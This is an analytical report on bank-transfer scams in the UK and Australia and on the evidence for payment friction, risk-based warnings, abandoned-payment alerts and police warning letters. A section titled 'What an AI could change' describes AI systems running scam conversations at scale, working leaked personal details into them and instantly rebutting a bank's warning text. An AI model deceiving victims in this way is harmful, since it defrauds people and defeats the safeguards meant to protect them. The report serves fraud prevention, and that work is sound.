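# Do payment friction and scam warnings work, and can they stop AI-driven persuasion fraud?

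## How a bank-transfer scam works and where a bank can step in

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal deceives someone into sending a payment, usually by bank transfer. "Push" means that the payer's bank sends the money on the payer's instruction. "Authorised" means that the account holder gave that instruction, whereas in an unauthorised fraud, such as a purchase with a stolen card number, a third party gives it. UK victims lost £316 million to APP scams in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), which reports data from the banks' trade body, UK Finance.

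Because the victim, not an intruder, sends the money, a bank has to change the customer's mind or hold the payment to prevent the loss. Most of its tools are forms of payment friction, meaning any step that slows or interrupts a payment so that the payer or the bank can reconsider it. The scammer tries to talk the customer past each step. Until now, people have mostly done this persuading, but AI systems can now do it too. We therefore need to know how well friction works against ordinary scammers and how much of that effect would remain if an AI did the persuading.

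### One payment, step by step

Carol, an invented customer, is 61 and has £18,000 in savings. She gets a text message, apparently from her bank, asking whether she has just spent £740 at an electronics shop. She replies that she hasn't. Ten minutes later a man calls, says he is Daniel from the fraud team, and reads out her address and the last four digits of her card. He says criminals have access to her account and she must move her savings to a "safe account" before noon. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern and says criminals often research a victim first, using data breaches and earlier scams.

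Carol's bank knows nothing of this. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) notes that scammers are often in contact with victims for a long time before any payment, on channels that banks cannot see. Phone calls are a partial exception. *Authorised Payment Fraud* (Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam, 2026), a toolkit from the London think tank RUSI, describes a data link that lets a bank check in real time whether a customer making a payment is on the phone, whether the call was inbound and how long it has lasted. A forty-minute inbound call is grounds for suspicion, but many people make legitimate payments during a call, for example to a builder.

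With Daniel still on the line, Carol opens her banking app and types in the account details he dictates. The payee name check then compares the name she typed with the name on the receiving account. It does not help her, because Daniel has given her the real name on the account and called its owner a "custodian". Some countries also require a minimum wait between adding a new payee and sending the first transfer. Jones and colleagues cite Mexico and Brazil as examples.

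She enters £9,000. Her bank, the sending provider, gives the payment a high risk score because it involves a new payee, half her savings and a long phone call. The score triggers a risk-based warning, which appears only when the system rates a payment as suspicious. In the warning, the bank asks whether anyone has told her to move money to keep it safe, and on the next screen it asks what the payment is for. She picks "transfer to my own account", as Daniel told her to. The bank still has doubts, so it holds the payment and a member of its real fraud team rings her.

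A phone call can reveal more than on-screen questions because the bank's employee can follow up an odd answer. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), a study of how to detect scams from customer-service conversations, includes a sample exchange about a $500 gift-card payment. The customer readily confirms the payment but doesn't mention the supposed utility company that was about to cut off her power until the employee asks why she used gift cards. Branch staff can pick up even more. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and came to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. Staff called the police, who arrested both men on suspicion of fraud. But in the APP cases that UK Finance recorded for 2025, victims made only 1% of their payments in a branch and 79% through a mobile app.

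Carol assures the caller that all is well, and the bank releases the payment. Seconds later the £9,000 reaches an account at another bank, the receiving provider. It is a mule account, which is an account that criminals use to receive or move the proceeds of fraud and that often belongs to someone else. This one belongs to a student who lent it to an acquaintance for £200. The receiving provider can also step in. It can refuse to open an account for a suspicious customer, monitor for unusual activity (such as a balance that jumps from £40 to £9,040) and freeze the money. Its systems react too slowly, and by one o'clock nearly all the money has left in four payments, some of it to a cryptocurrency exchange. At three o'clock Carol rings the number on the back of her card and her bank alerts the receiving provider, but only £60 of her money is left.

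Since October 2024, UK payment providers have had to reimburse eligible victims, with the sending and receiving providers sharing the liability (Regulation Tomorrow, *payment fraud falls by 73m following psr reimbursement scheme*, 2026). Carol may well get her savings back, but the criminals keep the £8,940 whether or not she does.

### Why the payment is hard to spot and hard to recover

When a thief uses a stolen card, the bank can check the device, location and passcode to work out whether the person paying is the customer. Carol passes all those checks because she is the customer. According to Business Quarter, criminals can exploit transactions that satisfy conventional authentication requirements. The bank needs to know whether Carol's reason for paying is true, but most of the evidence is in a conversation it cannot hear. UK Finance reports that the industry stopped 70p of every £1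 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, but gives no matching figure for APP scams.

The payment may not look unusual. Investment scams often begin with small payments, so the larger ones that follow fit an established pattern. UK Finance says a false invoice is harder to spot because companies regularly pay large invoices. A bank could stop more payments by lowering its threshold for suspicion, but nearly all of the extra payments it stopped would be genuine. *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), Axiom Economics' literature review for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, treats this as the central trade-off, because slowing or stopping legitimate payments also has economic costs.

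Recovering the money depends mostly on speed. Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system, carried 94% of the payments in the APP cases of 2025 and 80% of the money. The sending provider cannot reverse a completed transfer on its own and has to ask the receiving provider, which can freeze only what is still in the account. UK banks share a platform that passes fraud alerts in real time, and UK Finance believes it greatly improves the chance of freezing the money. But someone has to recognise the fraud before the mule account is emptied. The victim is often the last to recognise it, and in an investment or romance scam that can take years.

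### What the victim believes, and for how long

UK Finance sorts APP scams into eight types. The table shows five that differ in ways that affect a bank's chances of stopping them. The last two columns are averages per case, calculated from UK Finance's 2025 totals, where a case is one account rather than one person.

| Scam type | What the victim believes | Contact with the scammer | Payments per case | Average loss per case |
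|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | A seller will deliver the goods | Brief: an advert and some messages | 1.5 | £670 |
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | Their money is in danger and an official is helping | Short, urgent, one-to-one | 3.2 | £9,200 |
| Invoice | A real supplier or solicitor has changed bank details | Slight: often a false message within a genuine relationship | 1.6 | £17,900 |
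| Investment | Their money will grow | Long, with victims slow to notice the fraud | 3.8 | £14,900 |
| Romance | A partner needs help | Long, with trust built before the first request | 9.7 | £6,200 |

The other three are advance fee scams (the victim pays a fee to release a prize or secure a holiday), CEO fraud (the scammer poses as the victim's boss and orders an urgent payment) and impersonation of other organisations, such as the tax office.

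The eight types fall into two groups. In what UK Finance calls malicious redirection, which includes invoice and impersonation scams, the payer means to pay someone legitimate but the money goes to a criminal. In malicious payee scams, such as purchase, investment and romance scams, the money reaches the person the victim meant to pay, but that person is a fraudster. A name check can catch a redirected payment, but it may well report a perfect match for a malicious payee.

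Redirection scams fell from over half of authorised push payment (APP) losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. UK Finance thinks warnings and public campaigns probably explain the fall in police and bank impersonation. That is plausible, but the trend alone doesn't prove it, and UK Finance represents the banks that issue the warnings. UK Finance also says the growth is in scams where victims who trust the payee are likely to pay regardless of the warning.

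The long contact in a romance scam gives the bank nearly ten payments at which to step in, compared with one or two in a purchase scam. But by the fifth payment, the payee is already familiar from the bank's records, and the victim has more to lose by doubting the scammer. *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (2026), an analysis of victims' reports, describes how scammers follow a first payment with demands for "taxes" or "unfreezing fees", so the victim pays again to try to recover the money already sent. According to Axiom Economics, if the victim has doubts after a first payment, the scammer can settle them with fake evidence that the investment is doing well.

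Haste matters much more in some types of scam than in others. Axiom Economics describes impersonation scams as staged emergencies that keep the victim in a "hot", emotional state, while people are unlikely to decide on an investment quickly. If that is right, a delay of a few hours should help an impersonation victim like Carol more than someone who has watched a fake trading account grow for months.

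### How a measure that relies on the victim can fail

The name check, the warning, the questions and the phone call work only if Carol takes in what the bank tells her, accepts it and acts on it. This can go wrong in three ways.

A customer may not notice a warning, because people who pay bills every week learn to tap through whatever the app shows them. Axiom Economics calls this cognitive fatigue and muscle memory, and suggests showing fewer warnings and aiming them at riskier payments. However, its review inferred the problem from other kinds of consumer choice and did not measure it in bank customers.

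A payer may read the warning and not believe it, or not believe that it applies to her. By the time people reach the payment screen, they have usually decided to pay, and some just want to get the unpleasant part over with. Someone who is in love with the payee, or sure of the investment, has seen weeks of apparent evidence, which a two-sentence warning from a bank may not outweigh.

The scammer may also have prepared the victim for the warning, a practice known as coaching. Daniel told Carol that a warning would appear, why it would appear and which answer to choose. When the warning appears as he predicted, it may even make her trust him more.

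These failures call for different remedies. A larger, plainer warning may help a customer who isn't paying attention, but it does little for one who reads every word after the scammer has already explained it away. The receiving provider's checks do not depend on the victim. A hold depends partly on her, because the bank can stop the money without her consent but often releases it when she says she is sure.

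### What an AI could change

In AI-driven persuasion fraud, an AI system conducts the conversation and adapts it to what the victim says. AI would most likely affect the scale of these scams. Axiom Economics judges that impersonation scams do not scale easily, because they need one-to-one contact and identifying details about the target. Its review is about human fraudsters and does not connect these limits to AI, but it seems that a conversational system could loosen both, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once and work leaked personal details into each.

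AI could also reduce the time scammers spend on each victim. A romance scam that draws out ten payments takes a lot of a human scammer's time, which he has to weigh against an average loss to the victim of about £6,000. An AI system could send affectionate messages for months at very little expense, even to people who might never pay.

An AI could also reply faster than a human scammer. This would have made little difference in Carol's case, because she had Daniel on the phone. In a romance scam conducted by text message, though, a human scammer may be asleep or busy with other victims when the bank's warning appears, which gives the victim an evening to grow doubtful. An AI could answer within seconds and, if the victim pasted the warning into the chat, respond to its exact wording.

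It is hard to tell from bank data how often scammers already use AI. In a foreword to UK Finance's annual report, executives of BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, write that criminals use AI to personalise and automate their attacks. The report's case statistics record the scam type, the payment method and where the contact began, but not whether the victim was dealing with a person or an AI.

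## Experiments on warnings and payment screens

The most detailed test of payment screens is *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023), an online experiment with a simulated banking app. Nearly 9,000 UK adults were each given three payments to make or cancel, one of which was fraudulent. The share who paid the fraudster was 22% with an ordinary app and 4% with the best redesign. The Open Banking Implementation Entity, which sets technical standards for UK open banking and is funded by a levy on the nine largest current-account providers, commissioned and paid for the study.

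### Three payments and eight apps

Participants read short descriptions of three payment tasks: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop for sale on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. Each came with supporting evidence, such as an email or an advert. Each task had a genuine and a fraudulent version, and participants saw one fraudulent task, chosen at random, and two genuine ones, in random order. The fraudulent versions contained clues, such as awkward wording or a sender's address that didn't fit the message. Participants then opened the app, where the payment details were already filled in, and either paid or cancelled.

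Their earnings depended on judging each request correctly. Paying a genuine request earned half the amount, and paying a fraudulent one lost all of it. Cancelling a fraudulent payment cost nothing, but cancelling a genuine one cost a sum stated in the description. An interim report on the same experiment, Open Banking's *Using behavioral insights and experimentation to prevent APP fraud* (2021), reproduces the tax task, in which the bill was £1,345.90 and the penalty for wrongly refusing to pay it was £5,000. Paying the bill if it was genuine left a participant about £5,673 better off than refusing it (the £673 reward plus the avoided penalty), and paying it if it was fraudulent left them about £1,346 worse off. Paying was therefore the better bet whenever the chance of fraud was below about 81%, so the rewards for this task favoured paying even a rather suspicious bill. But £1,000 in the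 survey was worth only £1 in real money, and nobody could finish with less than zero.

The eight versions of the app came from combining three changes to an ordinary banking app modelled on Santander's. One change added prominent call-to-action buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank. Another added messages about how much the customer could lose and appeals to what other people do. The third replaced the standard warnings with risk-based ones and added questions about the payment. Each participant used the same version for all three payments.

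| Version of the app | Paid the fraudster | Genuine payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary app | 22% | 57% |
| Loss messages | 18% | 51% |
| Buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Loss messages and buttons | 8% | 37% |
| Risk-based warnings | 23% | 65% |
| Risk-based warnings and loss messages | 22% | 67% |
| Risk-based warnings and buttons | 4% | 50% |
| All three | 6% | 49% |

The buttons alone cut fraudulent payments by more than half, but they also cut genuine payments by a quarter. When risk-based warnings were added, fraudulent payments fell by 81% and genuine ones by only 12%, compared with the ordinary app. The combination reduced payments by a similar proportion in all three scams. The share of people who paid fell from 33% to 5% for the laptop, from 17% to 3% for the tax bill and from 16% to 3% for the kitchen.

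Risk-based warnings without the buttons did not significantly reduce fraud, but they raised the share of genuine payments that people completed, presumably because the app no longer showed warnings where they weren't needed. Open Banking offers two explanations for why fraud didn't fall significantly. People may need a reminder that they can cancel, and an easy way to do it, more than they need further information about scams. Or the warnings may have been unconvincing. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the only change it tested to the wording of the risk-based warning was adding the loss messages.

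Those messages cut fraud by 18% in the ordinary app but made no difference to the tax scam. Akesson and colleagues suggest that people facing a tax demand fear legal trouble more than losing the money. In the risk-based app with loss messages, the share of people who paid for the fraudulent laptop was 8 percentage points higher than in the ordinary app, though this could be due to chance, given the many comparisons.

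The timings don't show whether the buttons worked by making people stop and think. There was no significant difference in how long participants took, but individual times varied so much that the study could easily have missed one.

### How much of the result would survive outside the survey

Of the 15,888 people who entered the study, only 8,958 finished all three tasks. The dropouts probably didn't bias the comparison between versions of the app, because the eight groups ended up almost the same size, between 1,105 and 1,147 people, with similar ages and incomes. A bigger concern is whether the results apply to the wider public. People who finish a 20-minute survey may be unusually patient readers, and 89% of those using the ordinary app said they had read its text and warnings. Only 10% of finishers were 65 or over, well below that group's share of UK adults.

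The instructions also told participants that some payments might not be legitimate. This made them suspicious, and even with the ordinary app they refused 43% of genuine payments, far more than bank customers would in daily life. Akesson and colleagues argue that this suspicion made the redesigned apps seem to discourage genuine payments more than they would in practice. That seems right, but the same suspicion may also have made the buttons look better at stopping fraud, because a cancel button is most useful to someone who already has doubts. Other experiments share the problem. Before the simulated phone scam in *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a study of AI alerts during calls, the researchers told participants they were about to see either a scam attempt or a genuine notice from a prosecutor.

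The simulated bank was also much better at detecting scams than a real one. Its software classified every payment correctly for half the people with risk-based apps and raised some false alarms for the other half, but the researchers describe no scam that it missed. False alarms lowered the completion rate for genuine payments by about 3 percentage points and made no difference to fraud. So the 4% figure applies when the bank has recognised the scam and only has to persuade the customer. A real bank has to do both, and if its system doesn't flag Carol's £9,000 payment, she never sees the warning.

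No participant in the experiment was talking to a scammer like Daniel. They read the scam as a page of text, which could not answer their doubts or tell them which button to press. The researchers chose scams they could recreate online without phone calls, so the results don't cover live bank impersonation, and none of the three final tasks was an investment or romance scam. They expected the buttons to help customers who distrust the fraudster but feel unable to back out, whereas Carol trusts Daniel. The "save for later" button is a particular concern because the experiment recorded only whether people paid during the survey. A real victim could save a payment and send it an hour later, after the scammer has called back.

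Open Banking's interim figures are almost identical to the final ones, but they aren't independent confirmation, because the 8,606 people in the interim analysis were part of the same experiment. The interim report also describes a second trial, of apps that set up a payment and then send the customer to the bank's app to approve it. When the bank's app showed both the payee name check and the warning tied to the banks' refund code of the time, 20% of participants paid the fraudster. The figure was 26% when the other app showed the name check and the bank's app showed the warning, and 21% when the other app showed both. The result is tentative because the researchers had recruited only 1,478 of a planned 3,000 people, but it suggests that splitting the safety information between two apps makes it less effective.

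The ranking of the screens, with buttons well ahead of extra text, is the finding most likely to hold outside the experiment. All eight groups had the same instructions, static scams and small stakes, so those features can't explain why one screen did better than another. The size of the effect is much less certain. Axiom Economics notes that behavioural "nudges" in other fields have sometimes failed to replicate or had only small effects, and that few studies have tested anti-fraud nudges in real-world settings.

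### Whether the effects last

Habituation is the fading of a warning's effect as people see it repeatedly. Akesson and colleagues tested for it by comparing people who met the scam in their first task with those who met it in their third. With the ordinary app, 27% paid when the scam came first and 18% when it came third, so people grew more careful even without help. The loss messages cut payments by 8 points when the scam came first but did not reduce them when it came third. The researchers infer that participants became desensitised to the messages. They may be right, but each estimated effect has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference between the two effects is only just larger than chance might produce.

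The best version, with buttons and risk-based warnings, reduced fraud from 27% to 5% in the first task and from 18% to 1% in the third. The researchers describe the effect as stronger in the third task because the relative reduction was 94%, compared with 81% in the first. In percentage points, the reduction shrank from 22 to 17. The effect still persisted, unlike that of the loss messages.

Participants made three payments in about 20 minutes, which is weak evidence of how customers will respond to a screen they see for years. The buttons were also new to them, so novelty may explain part of the effect. *Improving Fraud Alert Engagement*, an article from the behavioural consultancy The Decision Lab, describes a three-week field experiment in which people regularly saw permission warnings before installing mobile apps, and their attention to the warnings dropped substantially. Those warnings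 were about app permissions, not payments, but a bank that showed the same screen before every transfer would risk the same drop in attention.

Another trial could help show whether the content of the message matters. *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* (Gulesci, 2024) is a registered plan by researchers from the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin to test 3,000 people with another simulated banking app. One group would see general fraud tips just before confirming a payment, another would see tips about the specific scam, a third would see a visual warning with little text, and the last would see an ordinary screen. The planned sample was large enough to detect a drop of about 3.5 percentage points, slightly less than the effect of the loss messages in the British experiment. The trial was due to finish by May 2025, but the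 registry entry contains no results.

In *Caught in the Net*, a later paper based on a survey of nearly 3,000 Irish adults, Central Bank researchers Us-Salam, Jose and Kelly (2026) found that people who knew more about fraud were less likely to have experienced it. They found no such link for general financial knowledge. A survey can't show that knowing about fraud protected people, since careful people may both learn more about scams and take fewer risks.

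Trials of scam education test this more directly, and the results are often disappointing. Kubilay and colleagues tested scam education online in Kenya in *Can You Spot a Scam?* (2023). A column on the experiment, *Financial fraud in developing countries*, reports that standard tips did not help people tell scams from genuine messages and made them too cautious about both. This was partly because official messages often contain the features that the tips teach people to distrust. British banks have a similar problem when they ring customers about fraud, because Daniel also rang about fraud.

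*Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 780 small-business owners in Nigeria judged whether 20 fictional messages were genuine. Some owners first received up to 25 minutes of training. The training did not significantly improve their judgements, though the estimated effect was larger with more training and the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Trained participants knew more about the signs of fraud four weeks later. They were also more confident in their answers but no more accurate, which could leave them worse off if it makes them complacent. The paper also cites a review of general financial education, in which even long courses had almost no effect on behaviour after 20 months.

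The strongest evidence for a lasting effect comes from Uganda. In *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud*, Bird and Mazer (2026) ran a randomised trial with 27,162 users of mobile money, a service for storing and sending money by phone. The trained group played an audio game about a couple with a small business who receive calls from scammers. Players pressed keys to choose responses under time pressure, heard what happened next and practised one routine: pause, check through a trusted channel, then refuse or report. Six to nine months later, they were losing 20% less money to fraud than the comparison group. They also used mobile money more, so the game hadn't reduced losses simply by scaring them away from it.

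The researchers sent the same text-message reminders to trained and untrained people. Among trained people, the share who filed a fraud complaint with the regulator rose by 0.36 percentage points from a base of 0.7%. The messages produced no protective response in untrained people. Bird and Mazer conclude that reminders and provider warnings work only when people already know what to do.

That goes too far for payment screens. A text message on an ordinary afternoon differs from a warning during a transfer, and the British participants responded to the buttons without any training. Still, the two results may have a common explanation, since the game and the buttons both gave people a specific action to take, while tips and loss messages mostly gave them information. The Ugandan scams also differ from Carol's. The average loss in Uganda was $22, and the game's examples were short calls about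 a PIN or a prize, without weeks of friendship beforehand.

### When almost every payment is genuine

One task in three was a scam in the British experiment. For every 100 participants, the best version of the app stopped 18 fraudulent payments and 14 genuine ones. That ratio looks favourable partly because scams were far more common in the experiment than they are in real life. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026), fraud affects roughly 1 payment in 10,000. That figure includes unauthorised fraud, so the share of payments that are APP scams is even smaller.

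Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 1,000 are scams, and the best screen works as it did in the experiment, cutting scam payments by 81% and genuine ones by 12%. If the bank shows the screen on every payment, it stops 810 scams and loses about 1.2 million genuine payments. If it shows the screen only on the 1% of payments that its system rates as riskiest, the number of scams it stops depends on how many are in that 1%.

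| Payments that trigger the screen | Scams stopped | Genuine payments dropped | Genuine payments dropped per scam stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 810 | 1,199,880 | 1,481 |
| Riskiest 1%, with all the scams | 810 | 11,880 | 15 |
| Riskiest 1%, with half the scams | 405 | 11,940 | 29 |
| Riskiest 1%, with a tenth of the scams | 81 | 11,988 | 148 |

The last column is 0.12 ÷ 0.81, or about 0.15, multiplied by the number of genuine payments per scam among those that trigger the screen. Redesigning the screen changes the 0.15, while better detection changes the number of genuine payments per scam, which ranges here from 99 to 9,999. A bank therefore has much more to gain from showing the screen on the right payments than from perfecting its wording.

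The 12% is the least certain input. If real customers, without a survey to make them suspicious, dropped only 1% of genuine payments, the number dropped per scam would fall to 123 when everyone sees the screen and to between 2 and 3 when the riskiest 1% of payments contains half the scams. But customers who get a false alarm may be more likely to give up than the average participant, because at least half of the genuine payments in the risk-based versions triggered no warning.

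A dropped payment is also less serious than a scam, since most people can pay their builder the next day. On UK Finance's averages for 2025, each payment in a police or bank impersonation scam was worth about £2,900. If a targeted screen leads customers to drop 29 legitimate payments for each scam payment it stops, it prevents about £100 of impersonation losses per dropped payment. For purchase scams, which average about £450 a payment, it prevents about £15. Showing the screen on every payment reduces these figures to about £2 for impersonation scams and 30p for purchase scams. A targeted screen looks easy to justify against impersonation scams and more debatable against purchase scams, while a universal screen looks unjustified against either.

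Targeting should slow habituation too. Someone who makes 25 transfers a month would see a screen 25 times a month if it appeared on every payment, but only about once every four months if it appeared on 1% of them.

The rarity of scams is also one reason Akesson and colleagues ran a survey instead of a trial in a working bank. They say a live trial might need many millions of payments and a reliable record of which ones were fraudulent. That is correct for small effects. If 1 payment in 10,000 is a scam, the standard formula (for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level) gives about 4.4 million payments per group to detect the 18% reduction from loss messages. Detecting an 81% reduction would take about 140,000 payments per group, or 1.4 million if scams were ten times rarer, which a large bank could easily reach.

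## What banks' alerts and warning letters do to real payments

Banks show scam alerts every day to customers making payments, so their records could help answer many of the questions that a survey experiment can't. But the figures they publish are mostly totals of abandoned payments, some of which may not have been scams. More informative evidence comes from Australia, where police and consumer agencies wrote to people who seemed to be sending money to scammers and then checked whether the transfers stopped.

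### How a live alert works

National Australia Bank (NAB), one of Australia's four largest banks, introduced payment alerts in March 2023. iTnews' *NAB prompts lead customers to reconsider $50m in payments* reports that when a customer enters a payee for the first time, the app queries the bank's software for scoring fraud risk. If the payment looks out of character or sets off another trigger, such as a first investment in cryptocurrency, the customer sees a checklist based on the unusual activity, according to Finextra's *NAB introduces payment prompts to protect customers from fraud*. The customer then continues or abandons the payment, and the bank records the choice.

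The alerts target invoice, investment, romance, and goods and services scams, but not bank impersonation, so someone in Carol's position might see a message about the wrong scam. A check on new payees also suits fake invoices better than romance scams, which involve repeated payments.

NAB customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments after an alert in November and December 2024, according to the bank's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025). The bank has published similar totals since 2023. The first total and the last three daily averages in the table are calculated from the bank's figures.

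| Period | Payments abandoned after an alert | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| March to July 2023 (15 weeks) | About A$30 million | A$290,000 |
| March 2023 to July 2024 | More than A$100 million | Roughly A$200,000 |
| November and December 2024 | A$48.5 million | A$795,000 |
| October 2024 to March 2025 | More than A$195 million | A$1.07 million |

The steep rise probably doesn't mean that the alerts became more persuasive. December was the biggest month of 2024, at A$26 million, so the total for the last three months of that year can't have been more than about A$75 million. That leaves at least A$120 million for the first three months of 2025. Scams and customers are unlikely to have changed that fast. NAB may have sent more alerts, or sent them on larger payments. Broker News' *NAB unveils enhanced payment alert technology* reported that the bank had already widened the system to cover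 invoice scams.

NAB (2023) reported that customers abandoned 12% of the payments that triggered an alert in the first 15 weeks. For the six months to March 2025, NAB (2025) reported almost a million alerts but no abandonment rate, which would be more useful than a total.

### Why an abandoned payment is not a prevented scam

NAB counts a payment as abandoned when the customer decides not to proceed after making enquiries or reviewing the details. The definition doesn't require anyone to establish that the payee was a scammer. NAB separately counts the A$48 million that it "stopped and recovered" in the same six months, meaning money that it blocked from leaving or later got back.

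Many abandoned payments are legitimate. The clearest evidence comes from Australia's payee name check, which is a different kind of prompt from NAB's alerts. In the Australian Banking Association's *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026), one bank reports that customers abandoned more than 450,000 payments after the check found no match. Just over 10,000 of these, about 2%, were going to accounts on the banks' shared list of suspect accounts. The share of scams must be higher, because new mule accounts won't be on the list yet. NAB's alerts are probably also more accurate than the name check, which flags every misspelling. But NAB's alerts also catch customers' own errors, and false alarms alone could produce an abandonment rate of 12%. In the British experiment with a simulated app, the best screen also cut genuine payments by 12%.

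Some victims will also abandon a payment and then send the money another way. A customer who gives up on a A$4,000 transfer may talk to the scammer and send it from another bank an hour later, but the first bank still records A$4,000 as abandoned.

Nor did NAB report a comparison group, meaning similar customers who made equally risky payments and saw no alert. Some of them would have stopped anyway, because they noticed a wrong digit or had second thoughts. The number of scams that an alert prevents is therefore:

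scam payments that trigger the alert × (share abandoned with the alert − share abandoned without it) × share of those victims who don't pay another way

Suppose 1,000 payments trigger an alert and 100 of them are scams. Customers abandon 50 of the scams and 70 of the genuine payments, which gives NAB's rate of 12%. If 10 of the 50 victims who abandon a payment would have done so without an alert, and another 10 pay by another route, the alert has prevented 30 scams. Now suppose only 10 of the 1,000 payments are scams and victims behave in the same proportions. If customers abandon 5 scams and 115 genuine payments, the bank again reports 12%, but the alert has prevented only 3 scams.

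Falling losses would be stronger evidence that alerts work than abandoned payments. NAB's *Right questions, right time* (2025) reports that customers' scam losses fell by 27% in six months. But by then the bank had also removed links from its text messages, blocked some payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and hired more fraud staff, so we can't tell from this figure how much the alerts contributed.

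### Letters to people who were already paying

The Australian letters are a harder test of a warning than most, because the recipients had already believed a scammer and sent money. Western Australia's police and consumer protection agency began sending letters in 2013 through Project Sunbird. Police used financial intelligence data to find transfers to Benin, Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo. Analysts then removed transfers that looked genuine, such as business payments and money that African migrants sent to relatives, according to WA ScamNet's *Operation/Project Sunbird*. Most of the remaining senders were in fake online relationships.

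The first letter, addressed to the household, said that someone there might be the target of a scam. If the transfers continued, a second letter, addressed to the sender by name, told them more firmly to stop. Some recipients also got a visit. SBS's *Broome scam victims 'need convincing'* reports that detectives were preparing to visit 20 people in one town who had received letters and had sent a total of A$76,684 to Africa.

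The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, ran a similar programme from August 2014 to December 2015. It used data from AUSTRAC, the agency that monitors money transfers, to find likely victims and to see whether they stopped sending money. *Using financial intelligence to target online fraud victimisation* reviews both programmes and a third, South Australia Police's Operation Disrepair.

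| Programme | Letters | Result | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird, March 2013 to July 2014 | 1,969 first letters | 66% of people stopped and 14% sent less | Transfers in the three months before and after the month of the letter |
| Sunbird, 2014–15, first letter | 842 in 2015 | 78% stopped, falling to 72% | Transfers in the next three months, then longer monitoring |
| Sunbird, 2014–15, second letter | 406 in 2015 | 62% stopped, falling to 50% | As above |
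| ACCC, first three months | Almost 1,500 | About 60% of people stopped | No overseas transfers for at least six weeks |
| ACCC, whole programme | More than 5,520 | 75% of risky transfers ceased | AUSTRAC transfer data |

The first row comes from The Conversation's *How to tackle cyber crime before people even know they’re a victim*, and the next two from WA ScamNet's *2015 Scams Review*, the project's own evaluation. The six-week result comes from an early ACCC statement, and the final one comes from the OECD's *Behavioural Insights and Public Policy* (2017). The last figure counts transfers, not people, so it doesn't show that the ACCC's letters worked better than Sunbird's.

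The longer monitoring shows that a short evaluation can make a warning look more effective than it is, because some people who stop paying later start again. About 1 in 13 of those who stopped after the first letter started again, compared with about 1 in 5 after the second. People who received the second letter had already ignored one official warning, so the higher rate is unsurprising. It is more surprising that half of them stopped and did not start again while the project was monitoring them.

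These percentages are far higher than NAB's 12%, but the two can't be compared directly because NAB counted single payments, most of them probably genuine, while Sunbird counted people whom analysts had already screened. Still, the letters had some advantages over an alert. They came from the police, were about money the recipient had actually sent, and arrived when the scammer might not be on the phone. Somebody else in the household could also open the first one. General publicity has none of these advantages, and *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, an evaluation of a mass-messaging campaign, found no significant effect.

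The main weakness is again the lack of a comparison group. A scam can end because the victim runs out of money, grows suspicious or talks to a relative. Some recipients may have made a single transfer they never meant to repeat, and the ACCC acknowledged that others weren't victims at all. All of these people would count as having stopped. After the first Sunbird letters, 66% of recipients stopped, but if, say, 40% would have sent nothing in the next three months anyway, the letters account for only 26 percentage points.

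The ACCC divided its letters equally among four versions, which used either direct or indirect language and stressed either avoiding a loss or making a gain. It measured how many people replied, not how many stopped paying. It received 233 replies to 4,700 letters, or 5%, with no clear difference between the versions. The OECD suggests that receiving a letter mattered more than its wording. That's plausible, but the trial can't confirm it because every group received a letter.

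The measure also missed displacement, where fraud moves to payment types or countries that are not covered. Cross (2016), in *Fraudsters change tactics as a crackdown cuts some losses*, supports the Sunbird approach but points out that it tracked transfers to only five countries. Scammers were starting to ask for payments to Asia, prepaid cards and transfers to mule accounts in Australia. Some victims Cross interviewed found a local account reassuring because they knew sending money overseas was risky. A letter about transfers to West Africa could have strengthened that belief.

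Statewide losses are also inconclusive. Reported losses to relationship scams in Western Australia fell by 55% in 2015, from A$10.9 million to A$4.9 million, but only 98 people reported such a loss that year, so a few large cases could change the total a lot. Cross cites a smaller fall of 26% in the money that Sunbird tracked.

The letters probably persuaded some people to stop, since they targeted people who were still sending money and most of the transfers ended soon afterwards, but it is not known how many. All three programmes had closed for lack of resources by 2019, according to The Mandarin's *Work needed to prevent online fraud, AIC says* (2019), which reports on a paper by the Australian Institute of Criminology. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre has since piloted a scheme in which banks refer customers who are still involved in a romance scam to support organisations, but it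 received few referrals.

### Other trials and surveys

Trials outside banking tend to end well before any payment. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) tested spoken alerts, based on a Google design, on blind and sighted people in realistic scam calls. The study recorded only whether people took the first step of pressing 1, so it could not show whether the alerts would stop someone from giving away personal details later in the call.

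A larger trial may show whether prevention messages change the behaviour of people who have already lost money to fraud. City of London Police and the University of Cambridge planned to send messages in several formats to between 2,000 and 3,000 fraud victims in England and Wales. The College of Policing's *Fraud victim crime prevention RCT* still listed the trial as ongoing in June 2026, three months after its due date.

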